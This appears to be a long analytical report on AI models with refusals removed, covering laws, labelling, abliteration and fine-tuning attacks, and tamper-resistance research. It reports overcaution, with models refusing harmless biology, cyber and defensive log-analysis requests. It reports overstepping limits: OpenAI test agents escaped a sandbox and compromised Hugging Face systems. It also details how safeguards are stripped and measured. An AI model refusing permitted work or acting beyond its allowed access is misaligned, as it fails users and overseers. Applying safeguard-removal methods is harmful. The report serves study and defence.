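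These lists don't require developers to disclose the method, data or stage of safety training. A developer that relies on refusals to reduce a catastrophic risk would have to mention them, since the framework must cover its mitigations, but a sentence or two could be enough. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban could apply to a developer that exaggerated how well its refusals resist removal, but it would be much harder to use against a statement as vague as "we applied mitigations".

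New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely follows California's approach. The trade publication The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Faster reporting could reveal failures sooner, but merely answering a request the model should have refused would not usually count as a critical incident.

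Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors can check a developer's account against internal records that a public card leaves out. But if the developer's framework promises little about safety training, the auditor will have little to check about refusals. The three state laws all require developers to publish a framework and report incidents, but these shared requirements don't include describing safety training in detail or disclosing model versions without refusals.

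## How developers describe versions that do not refuse

Labels for versions of a model that refuse less than the ordinary one include "helpful-only" (the term in the European code), "refusal-suppressed", "reduced refusals", "uncensored" and "abliterated". Some of these labels describe what somebody did to the model and others only how the result should behave, but people often use them interchangeably.

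### What the labels cover

A version of a model can refuse less for four reasons. The developer may never have trained it to refuse. Somebody may have trained it to stop refusing, or edited its weights to suppress refusals. Or it may be the same model that customers use, running without the usual separate filters.

Switching off filters leaves the model itself unchanged, so it will normally still refuse whatever it learned to refuse. The OpenAI models that SecureBio tested without filters differed greatly in how often they refused, so readers can infer little about a model's refusal rate from the phrase "without filters" alone.

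| Label | Never taught to refuse | Refusals trained away | Weights edited | Only filters off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Refusal-suppressed | No | Yes, for Inkling | Possible | No |
| Reduced refusals | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Uncensored | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Abliterated | No | No | Yes | No |

"Abliterated" is the most precise of the five terms about method, but it doesn't indicate how many refusals remain. "Uncensored" describes a claimed result and could refer to almost any method.

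The words "abliterated" and "uncensored" are now common on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that the platform listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, from the security company ThreatDown, reported more than 6,000 models that publishers had tagged with words such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", and 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. The two counts cover different sets of models, and a publisher's tag doesn't show that a model complies. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because one person can download a model many times.

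### Anthropic's wording, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic defined "helpful-only" snapshots as models "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed". A snapshot is a copy of the model saved during training. The company tested several helpful-only snapshots, several others that had gone through broad safety training, and the final release candidate. Its assessment of catastrophic risks used the scores of all of them, because some snapshots did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work.

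"Removed" in the definition could mean that the developer skipped harmlessness training or that it trained a finished model to comply. The results may differ, because training has changed the retrained model's behaviour on dangerous subjects twice, and each change could have damaged some ability or left some reluctance behind.

Anthropic checked whether its models complied during dangerous-capability tests. According to a passage of the card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, another Claude model searched 1,000 test transcripts for refusals, deliberate mistakes and half-hearted help. The transcripts came from several snapshots, including a helpful-only one.

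Later cards rely more on the word "safeguards", which can mean filters, training or both. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported cybersecurity results with and without safeguards. Without them, the model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of the tests, and with them it was about equal.

In June 2026 Anthropic also used "safeguards" to describe a product, introducing Claude Mythos 5 as a configuration with "relevant safeguards lifted" for a small number of trusted partners. The September card for version 5.1 is harder to follow. Anthropic wrote that the helpful-only version "does not include any safeguards" and, in the next paragraph, that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity, with only some of Claude Fable 5.1's restrictions relaxed.

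The test results show that Mythos 5.1 is not a helpful-only model. As a coding and computer-use agent, it refused malicious requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and Anthropic tested a separate helpful-only variant of it for influence campaigns. Mythos 5.1 also has the same weights as Fable 5.1, so it probably keeps its trained refusals and runs with fewer filters, while the helpful-only variant probably has no trained refusals or filters. A reader who saw only the words "no safeguards" would think Mythos 5.1 is much less restrained than it is.

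The card is clearer about outside testing. There, Anthropic refers to versions "with harmlessness training, without it, or both", which at least shows that the versions differ in their training.

### OpenAI's "reduced cyber refusals"

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

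The test, ExploitGym, measures whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out through an unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They found exposed Hugging Face credentials and compromised parts of the platform's production systems between July 11 and 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until July 20.

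In its July statement, OpenAI does not explain how it reduced the refusals. It says separately that it runs this test without its production classifiers, the filters that would normally block high-risk cyber activity. "Reduced refusals" may refer only to the missing filters, in which case GPT-5.6 Sol was the same model that customers use. OpenAI may instead have retrained the model, edited it, given it different instructions, or used a version that never had the full refusal training. OpenAI also did not say what share of cyber requests the models still refused, or whether their refusals on other subjects had changed.

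A month later, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents "ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards", which suggests that more than the classifiers had changed. Some of the other changes were outside the model, since the agents also lacked OpenAI's production system prompts and its automatic review of risky actions. OpenAI also wrote that research workloads often lack production safeguards "such as safety classifiers and model training". The mention of training is the best clue that some research models have weaker refusals built in, but it refers to research workloads in general rather than to these agents in particular.

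Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which companies can use as they are or rewrite. The omission matters because telling a model that an attack is authorised can make it refuse less without any change to its weights.

Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they had no such request to refuse, though ThreatDown argued that the decision to reduce safeguards made the incident possible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the system prompt and surrounding software from ChatGPT, neither of which changes the refusals in a model's weights. Some agents also held back without any such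 help, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and declined to join. Reducing a model's cyber refusals evidently doesn't remove all restraint, and a model that reliably refuses harmful requests could still do harm that nobody requested.

On August 4, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in tests by outside organisations. It used the loose phrase "lowered safeguards" for such tests in general, but was more exact about the UK AI Security Institute's test, which it said was run with the cyber classifiers disabled.

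OpenAI's less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%, and a version that OpenAI already offered to defenders responded to 2%. These rates are far more informative to a customer than the description "less restricted", but they don't show whether OpenAI changed the model, its filters or both.

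Google accepted the category of helpful-only versions when it signed the European code, but the code doesn't require it to use the term in public.

### A military model with edited weights

EdgeRunner AI builds language models for military use, and its researchers have been much more open about removing refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue that soldiers have legitimate, often urgent reasons to ask about violence, weapons and terrorism, and that a model must not refuse to answer.

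US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 test questions without help from AI. They aimed for questions that were realistic and common but also likely to provoke a refusal, so the results overstate how often models would refuse a soldier's questions in ordinary use. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones. They counted refusals separately from deflections, in which the model gives a vague reply or changes the subject, and from blank responses, which probably came from filters outside the model.

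DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of the questions, the most of any public model, and GPT-5 Nano answered the fewest, 1.5%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, 98.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 33.5% and returned a blank for another 12.8%, so counting the blanks as refusals would have made the model itself look more restrictive than it was.

EdgeRunner fine-tuned its 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and both models answered 3.0% of the questions. Fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes weakens refusals by accident, but EdgeRunner's military training left them almost unchanged. Another EdgeRunner model, fine-tuned from one by the French company Mistral, answered 63.7% without abliteration. The choice of starting model can evidently matter about as much as removing refusals.

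The researchers then abliterated the 20-billion-parameter model at many strengths. The changes in this selection are relative to the unedited model's scores. The general tests include TruthfulQA.

| Version | Military questions answered | Military tasks | General tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0% | – | – | – |
| Light edit | 39.2% | −0.1% | −0.9% | −7.6% |
| Version the paper highlights | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
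| Stronger edit | 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% | −15.8% |
| Very strong edit | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |
| Strongest edit | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% |

"Eliminating" in the paper's title describes an aim. The highlighted version still refused 29.0% of the military questions and 57% of the general harmful requests that the researchers had used to tune the edit. Removing the last few refusals badly damaged the model, and the version with the strongest edit answered fewer questions than the one before it, presumably because of that damage.

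Arditi and colleagues found little loss of ability in their edited models, except on TruthfulQA. FitzGerald and colleagues found a similar pattern only with moderate edits. They also tested an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 12B made by someone else. It answered 95.5% of the military questions, up from 41.8%, and its output had drifted little from the original's by a standard measure. Yet it lost an average of 12.3% on the general tests and 27.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Low drift is therefore weak evidence that an edited model is as capable as before.

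EdgeRunner keeps its tests of military tasks private for security reasons, so most outsiders can't check the 2% loss, although US service members and civil servants can ask for an audit. The refusal test records whether a model answered but doesn't check whether the answer was right. The researchers work for a company that would benefit from demand for specialised military models.

They regard abliteration as a stopgap. For the long term, they recommend training military models without the examples that teach these refusals. They would still keep safety training, dropping only the behaviours that interfere with a mission. They would also keep the modified models under strong security and away from vulnerable people such as children.

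### A commercial version of GLM-5.3

The Palo Alto start-up Abliteration is targeting a broader market and has offered less evidence. On August 31, 2026, it launched a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company promotes it for offensive cyber work, testing AI agents, and other tasks that most models refuse.

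Abliteration claims that it removed only the mechanisms behind refusals, leaving GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding ability unchanged. The military results are a good reason to test that claim, though they come from different models, and GLM-5.3 may have lost more or less than those did. Wright's article includes no before-and-after scores and no refusal rate.

The company's slogan is that its AI "doesn't say no", but a spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. These limits could come from refusals that remained after the company edited the model, from later training or from a separate filter. Wright blurs training and editing, describing the company's models as "intentionally trained" to handle questionable tasks and then explaining that the company edited GLM-5.3 to remove refusals.

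### The case for such models and the objections

The practical argument for removing refusals is that models sometimes refuse legitimate requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about biology and cybersecurity. According to ThreatDown, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company's security team gave the attack logs to a commercial model, whose safeguards blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone had removed the second model's refusals, so it is a better argument for having open-weight models than for removing their refusals.

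Models that do not refuse have other legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR they could help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said police might use a modified model to simulate attacks.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that automates abliteration, makes a more political argument. He regards AI models as tools, much like search engines, and objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. He told NPR that existing power structures will become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models. Giving vetted organisations a less restricted model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, addresses the practical complaint about refusals but not Weidmann's objection, and arguably worsens the inequality he describes.

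The most obvious objection is misuse. NPR's examples include someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended an abliteration tool to someone planning scam calls. This evidence is anecdotal and will probably stay that way, because people run these models on their own computers, where the developers can't see their questions.

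Hunter worries more about models encouraging people than about models giving them dangerous information. He described abliterated models that cheerfully praise the idea of building a bomb, and he fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. A model can encourage someone without containing any dangerous information, so tests of uplift could miss the problem.

Critics of the GLM-5.3 version also object to companies selling access to it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a grey market in modified models. The federal government introduced a safety check for new models in August, but it is voluntary and exempts open-source models.

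Mistaken refusals are a better reason to make narrow changes for known users than to offer everyone a model that doesn't refuse. A security analyst who needs help with an exploit doesn't need a model that will discuss nerve agents. Weidmann's argument supports general availability, but it requires accepting that people with bad intentions will get the same model as everyone else.

### What a reader needs to know about any such version

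To interpret any of these labels, a reader needs to know which model was changed, how it was changed, what it still refuses, what side effects the change had and who has access to the result. Public descriptions of the main cases vary widely in which of these facts they include.

| | Anthropic's helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's test models, in its July statement | EdgeRunner's edited model | Abliteration's GLM-5.3 |
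|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model | Military version of gpt-oss-20b | GLM-5.3 |
| Type of change | Harmlessness training "removed" | Filters off, refusals reduced in an unstated way | Weights edited | Weights edited |
| Remaining refusals | Checked in a sample of transcripts | Not stated | 29.0% of military questions | Two subjects named, no rate |
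| Side effects | Strengths varied between snapshots | Not stated | About 2% loss on military tasks | None, according to the company |
| Access | Used in Anthropic's own tests | Used in OpenAI's own tests | Meant for military users | Sold commercially |

The starting model determines most of what a version that does not refuse knows, and how much it refused before anyone changed it. How the version was made affects what testing it can show. A version that never learned to refuse may be a good guide to a model's knowledge, but someone who downloads the released weights has to start with a model that learned to refuse, and may not be able to turn it into an equally capable version that does not.

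A refusal rate is useful only when reported with the name of the test. Measuring side effects requires scores from before and after refusals were removed, on tasks that matter for the intended use. Access also matters because the same model poses different risks in a locked-down laboratory, behind a service that can ban customers, and as a public download. The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to assume that the laboratory is safe.

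## Claims that a model resists the removal of refusals

A developer could try to make its model tamper-resistant, so that its safeguards survive changes to the weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, but the companies that release the leading open-weight models claim very little tamper resistance for them.

### Who claims tamper resistance

Thinking Machines assumes that people can strip the refusals from its open-weight models, and no major developer appears to have claimed that people cannot do this to a model it released. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that no open-weight laboratory had convincingly demonstrated a solution in public. He also knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published a test of the model's resistance to abliteration. His article appeared in July 2026 in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism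 journal published at West Point.

Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release (further training meant to remove safeguards or raise dangerous capability). Thinking Machines has since reported it for Inkling. Both companies tested what the altered models could do, not how much work it took to alter them.

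Whether the largest models resist the removal of refusals may be unknown. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 27, 2026. Hadley wrote that nobody outside the company could say how well the model's safeguards would survive. Its size offers some protection because few people can run such a large model at home, but he regards this as a logistical problem that disappears once somebody with enough hardware offers a copy without refusals as a service. Researchers have already removed refusals on chosen subjects from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

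The explicit claims come from researchers and concern experimental models that are small by current standards. *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, claims in its full title that filtering "builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight LLMs", and the team released the models it trained. Other groups have published versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with added defenses. The methods used in these projects change a model's knowledge, its response to further training, or its representation of refusal.

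### Filtering dangerous material from the training text

A model trained without text about a dangerous subject has less knowledge of it for anyone to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* describes several models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about biology that could help with weapons. The stricter of two filters removed 8–9% of all documents, many of them harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

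The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. After 10,000 steps (updates of the weights), the models still did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about the subject. Defences added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models showed no loss of general ability. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid the other defences in the comparison.

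Filtering did not stop models from using information they were given. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, then gave the models the abstract containing each answer, as a search tool might. The filtered models answered well. Adding another defence, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful subjects, made them worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

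These models had no ordinary refusals to remove, because the team did not train them as chat assistants. A filtered model that later learned to refuse could lose its refusals as easily as any other, and would then try to help while knowing little about the subject. The result therefore supports the claim that a filtered model is less dangerous than an unfiltered one once its refusals are removed, but not the claim that its refusals are harder to remove.

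The researchers suggest why filtering works for knowledge but not for behaviour. Specialised scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. A model needs no precise knowledge to use toxic language or try to comply with a harmful request. In other researchers' experiments, models trained on text filtered for toxic content were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text.

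A University of Oxford announcement quotes Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That is stronger than the paper's conclusions. The paper describes 10,000 training steps as not very much in absolute terms, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and it warns that better attacks might succeed. It suggests that finding good training data may be the harder part for an attacker. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 building the harmless substitute data and tests used in the paper. But nobody yet knows how much data an attacker would need, and all the evidence comes from small models answering multiple-choice and similar questions.

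Some researchers have tried to do more than leave material out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With a billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. Models learned somewhat less from the remaining text when suppression was stronger, although this trade-off improved in larger models. The *Deep Ignorance* team instead trained its models on false information about biological threats. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the questions it was meant to make them fail.

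Developers' statements about filtering need checking against these experiments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, but "filtering" can mean many things. Reflection filtered sexual and other "not safe for work" content and personal data out of the pretraining text of its Beam model, which would not keep the model from learning about pathogens. It plans to add detection tailored to individual harms.

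Thinking Machines is interested in withholding dangerous knowledge but calls it "an active research question rather than an established solution". The company thinks that much dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific experimental findings, which a model has to read somewhere. The company's main concern is that a capable enough model could work out the missing facts. Experiments so far can't settle this, because the models tested are too weak to do such reasoning well.

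### Training against tampering

Other methods leave the knowledge in place and aim to make the safeguards survive further training. In one, the developer simulates attacks during safety training and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. Others disrupt the internal processing that leads to harmful answers, or aim to make the model useless if someone retrains it for harm.

Casper and colleagues report that papers on defences against harmful fine-tuning often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack these defences, however, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. The UK AI Security Institute says a few dozen training examples can undo current methods in minutes.

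Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran the broadest of these checks. They took 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had specially defended, and tried nine kinds of tampering on each. For each combination they searched for the version that gave the most harmful answers without losing more than 10% of the model's score on a test of general knowledge. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. (A higher score here means more harm, the reverse of the scores on the Inkling card.)

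Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The best defended model's worst score was 0.12 lower than that of ordinary Llama 3, but the defence also made it much worse on the knowledge test. Before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on that test, while the ordinary model scored about 0.45. The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and again none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut Llama's knowledge scores to below 0.10, and it still gave harmful answers after tampering.

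One of the five defended models lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless material. That could help users who weaken refusals by accident, but the model was about as vulnerable to deliberate attacks as an undefended one. Most of the models had no more than 8 billion parameters. In a smaller set of tests, undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones.

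Defences against fine-tuning often do little against abliteration, which takes less compute, so an attacker could try it first. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) propose including abliteration in the defensive training, which they say makes both kinds of attack less successful.

### Spreading refusal through the model

Several defences against abliteration try to make refusal depend on more than one direction in the model's activations, or to make the refusal direction harder to find.

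*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) argues that abliteration works because ordinary refusals are short and all sound alike. Its defence is to train models on longer refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, decline the request, and then explain the ethical reason. Three small models trained this way refused every harmful test request before abliteration and 90.9%, 92.7% and 96.7% of them afterwards. According to Young, abliteration lowered the refusal rates of the models without this training by 70–80 percentage points.

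The defence's own designers chose the tests that produced these impressive figures. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, lists the attacks used to test each earlier one, and each team had chosen its own. One earlier method trains the model while simulating the erasure of its refusal direction, and Young reports that it cut the success of attacks on Llama 3 from 53% to 10%. But Hossain and colleagues tested five models, including one with this defence, and attacks succeeded against all five once they tried a wider range.

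Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edited model weights to disguise the refusal direction from anyone looking for it. After abliteration, a defended Llama 3 refused only 2.16 points more often than an undefended one. The defence raised Gemma 2's refusal rate by 14.70 points, with a greater loss of usefulness, but the rate of harmful answers stayed about the same.

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, looked at whether safety measures during pretraining spread refusal more widely. They used six versions of a small model, SmolLM2, whose creators had applied different combinations of safety measures. These included keeping only safe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, labelling harmful text, and adding example refusals. The researchers also included the ordinary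 SmolLM2 and three models from other developers. They abliterated all ten models and gave the 20 systems, original and abliterated, the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

The version with all the measures resisted the edit best and still refused most harmful prompts afterwards. The version with only safe text and rewritten passages refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the edit, but answered many of them afterwards. Of these two versions, the one with the higher refusal rate at release was therefore less resistant to the edit.

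The paper concludes that refusal training alone is the most fragile measure. This fits the results for ordinary chat models, but none of the six SmolLM2 versions had refusal training alone, so the experiment did not isolate its effect. The models were also very small (1.7 billion parameters), and the researchers tried only one kind of edit. Qwen3 lost none of its refusals in this test. It may be resistant, or this particular edit may not work on it.

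### Young's comparison of older and newer models

Refusals might be harder to remove from newer models, even those without special defences, because ordinary safety training has improved. The developer of a popular abliteration tool has said that the usual edits increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of open-weight models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. The models in the four main pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth pair were small Qwen models.

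Young edited each model in several ways, with nominally the same number of attempts and the same limit on how much its behaviour could change on harmless prompts. He then gave the edited models 972 harmful prompts that he had not used to choose the edits. He used WildGuard, a model trained to classify answers, to judge which responses were refusals.

Some of the edits suppressed directions associated with refusal, and the rest adjusted the weights towards a goal without first identifying a direction. Each number in the table is the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

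| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After the other kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

There is no general trend towards resistance in newer models. Compared with older models, they kept from 1 point less to 37 points more refusal after direction-based edits, and from 26 points less to 34 points more after the other kind of edit.

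The first column matters because some newer models refused more often before editing. The newer Mistral Small's refusal rate was 17.9 points higher than its predecessor's before editing and slightly lower afterwards. Its developer had apparently taught it to refuse more without making the refusals harder to remove.

Much of the remaining variation could be due to chance. The software searches for a good edit partly at random, so two searches on the same model can find different edits. When Young repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen models, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2. For one kind of edit, the newer small model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older one's in the first run, but the difference vanished in the second.

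Young estimated from these repeats that a single result has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. A comparison between two models includes the chance variation of both, so its standard deviation is 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. A difference of up to about 26 points (two standard deviations) between two individual edited models could easily be due to chance. Averages in the table that combine several edits vary somewhat less.

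Only the 36.9-point increase for OLMo exceeded this variation under both of Young's estimates, and even that increase would not exceed it if the variation were near the top of its plausible range. The large changes for Qwen (+34.4) and Gemma (−26.0) each come from a single search and exceeded the variation under only one estimate. Young ran no repeats on the larger models, so he had to assume that their results vary about as much as those of the small ones.

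The OLMo result also doesn't show that the newer model resists removal in general, since it kept far more refusals than its predecessor after one family of edits but slightly fewer after the other. Results also varied between edits to Gemma-4-31B. It refused 90.1% of the harmful prompts after one edit, slightly more than the original's 89.3%, but only 0.6% after another. A developer that had tried only the first edit could have claimed in good faith that the model was resistant.

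### How effort and prompts change the verdict

Young's results depend on the limits he set. He allowed 100 attempts for each search and restricted how much the edited model could drift from the original. Other people had publicly shared their own edits of the same models, made without these limits. Young tested eight of these, and four refused less than his best version of the same model. His best edit of Olmo-3.1-32B still refused 10.8% of the prompts, while a public version refused 0.7%, with little change in general ability. The refusal rate after a fixed amount of effort is therefore an upper limit on what would remain after a more determined attempt.

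Hossain and colleagues found an even starker contrast when they varied the strength of an attack. Against a weak attack, which used few training steps and little harmful data, one defence cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82, whether or not the defence was carefully tuned. The claim that this model "resists fine-tuning" would therefore be true only for the weak attack.

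The choice of prompts can reverse a verdict too. Of Young's 972 prompts, 772 came from four public collections and 200 from a set of requests for malicious code that he had compiled himself. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model refused 6.8 points less often than the older one on the public prompts and 49.3 points more often on the code prompts. Weighting the two results by the number of prompts gives the overall increase of 4.7 points in the table:

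(772 × −6.8 + 200 × 49.3) ÷ 972 ≈ +4.7

That average describes neither set, because Gemma's refusals became much harder to remove this way on the code prompts and slightly easier to remove on the others. The OLMo increase appeared in both sets, though it was much smaller on the code prompts.

### What counts as a refusal

The simplest way to score refusals is to search each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Another is to have a second model read the request and the answer and judge whether the answer is a refusal. Young cites an unreviewed report from people who work on an abliteration tool, in which keyword matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts where a judge model found more than 33.

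Suppose the keyword search finds 4 refusals among an edited model's 100 answers, and the judge finds 34 among the same 100 answers. By the keyword count, residual refusal is 4% and the removal almost completely succeeded. By the judge's count, it is 34%, and the developer could say that about a third of the refusals survived.

Invented answers to a request for help with a weapon show how the methods can disagree.

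| Answer | Keyword search | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Refusal | Refusal |
| "A safer topic would be the history of chemistry." | Not a refusal | Refusal |
| "I cannot recommend this, but here is how it works", followed by full instructions | Refusal | Not a refusal |

A keyword search misses evasive answers like the second and counts warnings like the third as refusals. Young expected his keyword counts to be too low overall, but they weren't. When he searched only the beginning of each answer, as the abliteration tool does, keyword matching and the judge agreed on average but differed by about 7 points, in either direction, for a typical model. When he searched the whole answer, keyword matching gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than the judge's, mainly because long answers often contain a disclaimer somewhere. Agnihotri and colleagues also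 found that disclaimers made keyword matching count too many refusals.

Judges make mistakes as well. Agnihotri and colleagues had two people label 200 answers, and they agreed on 195. ChatGPT-5's labels had a correlation of about 0.98 with the human labels, compared with about 0.75 for keyword matching, and some smaller models did far worse. But the 200 answers came from only ten prompts. Models were also poor judges of themselves. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled almost all of their own families' answers to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 did not label as refusals.

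Young did not have people check WildGuard's judgments, and nobody has validated WildGuard on the output of edited models. WildGuard also comes from Ai2, which made both OLMo models and trained them partly on prompts from WildGuard's dataset. This could have affected the study's most important result, the increase for OLMo, so Young also used a judge from another developer. With that judge, the increase was 32.3 points rather than 36.9, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain it.

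An answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. Of the answers from the edited versions of the larger models that WildGuard had not counted as refusals, another classifier judged 75.1% harmful. At that rate, about 50 of the 66 non-refusals in the example would be harmful. The rest might be vague, confused or irrelevant.

### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark addresses a threat that most public refusal tests cover only partly. In the pilot, which Hadley reported in July 2026, his team graded nearly 2,500 answers to terrorism-related requests from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. The team gave each model one chance to answer each request and did not try to change a refusal with further prompts.

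The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they began with a refusal or warning and then gave the full content anyway, which Hadley calls "hedged compliance". A keyword search would probably count many of those answers as refusals, which would put the refusal rate closer to 72%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about topics like operational security and planning. They complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

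Two of the 27 were open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed by members of the public. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%. Hadley's team also tested the original models, but his article doesn't give separate rates for them, so readers can't tell how much of the compliance was due to the modification. The article also doesn't report how the safeguards were removed or how long it took. The results show that modified versions that refuse few or no requests are in circulation, but they are weaker evidence of how hard such versions are to make.

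The pilot is most useful as a warning against using ordinary refusal rates to judge how well a model resists the removal of refusals. Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked with Claude as one of the two safest, but its weights are open, so anyone can edit them.

Hadley wants developers of frontier open-weight models to try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish the results. Young's experience suggests that for outsiders to trust such a test, it would have to include both families of edits, repeated runs, harmful prompts from more than one source, at least two judges, and a sample of answers checked by people. The developer would also have to say how much effort it allowed and how much damage to the model it tolerated. Hadley thinks a competent team could settle the question for a frontier model in a few weeks.

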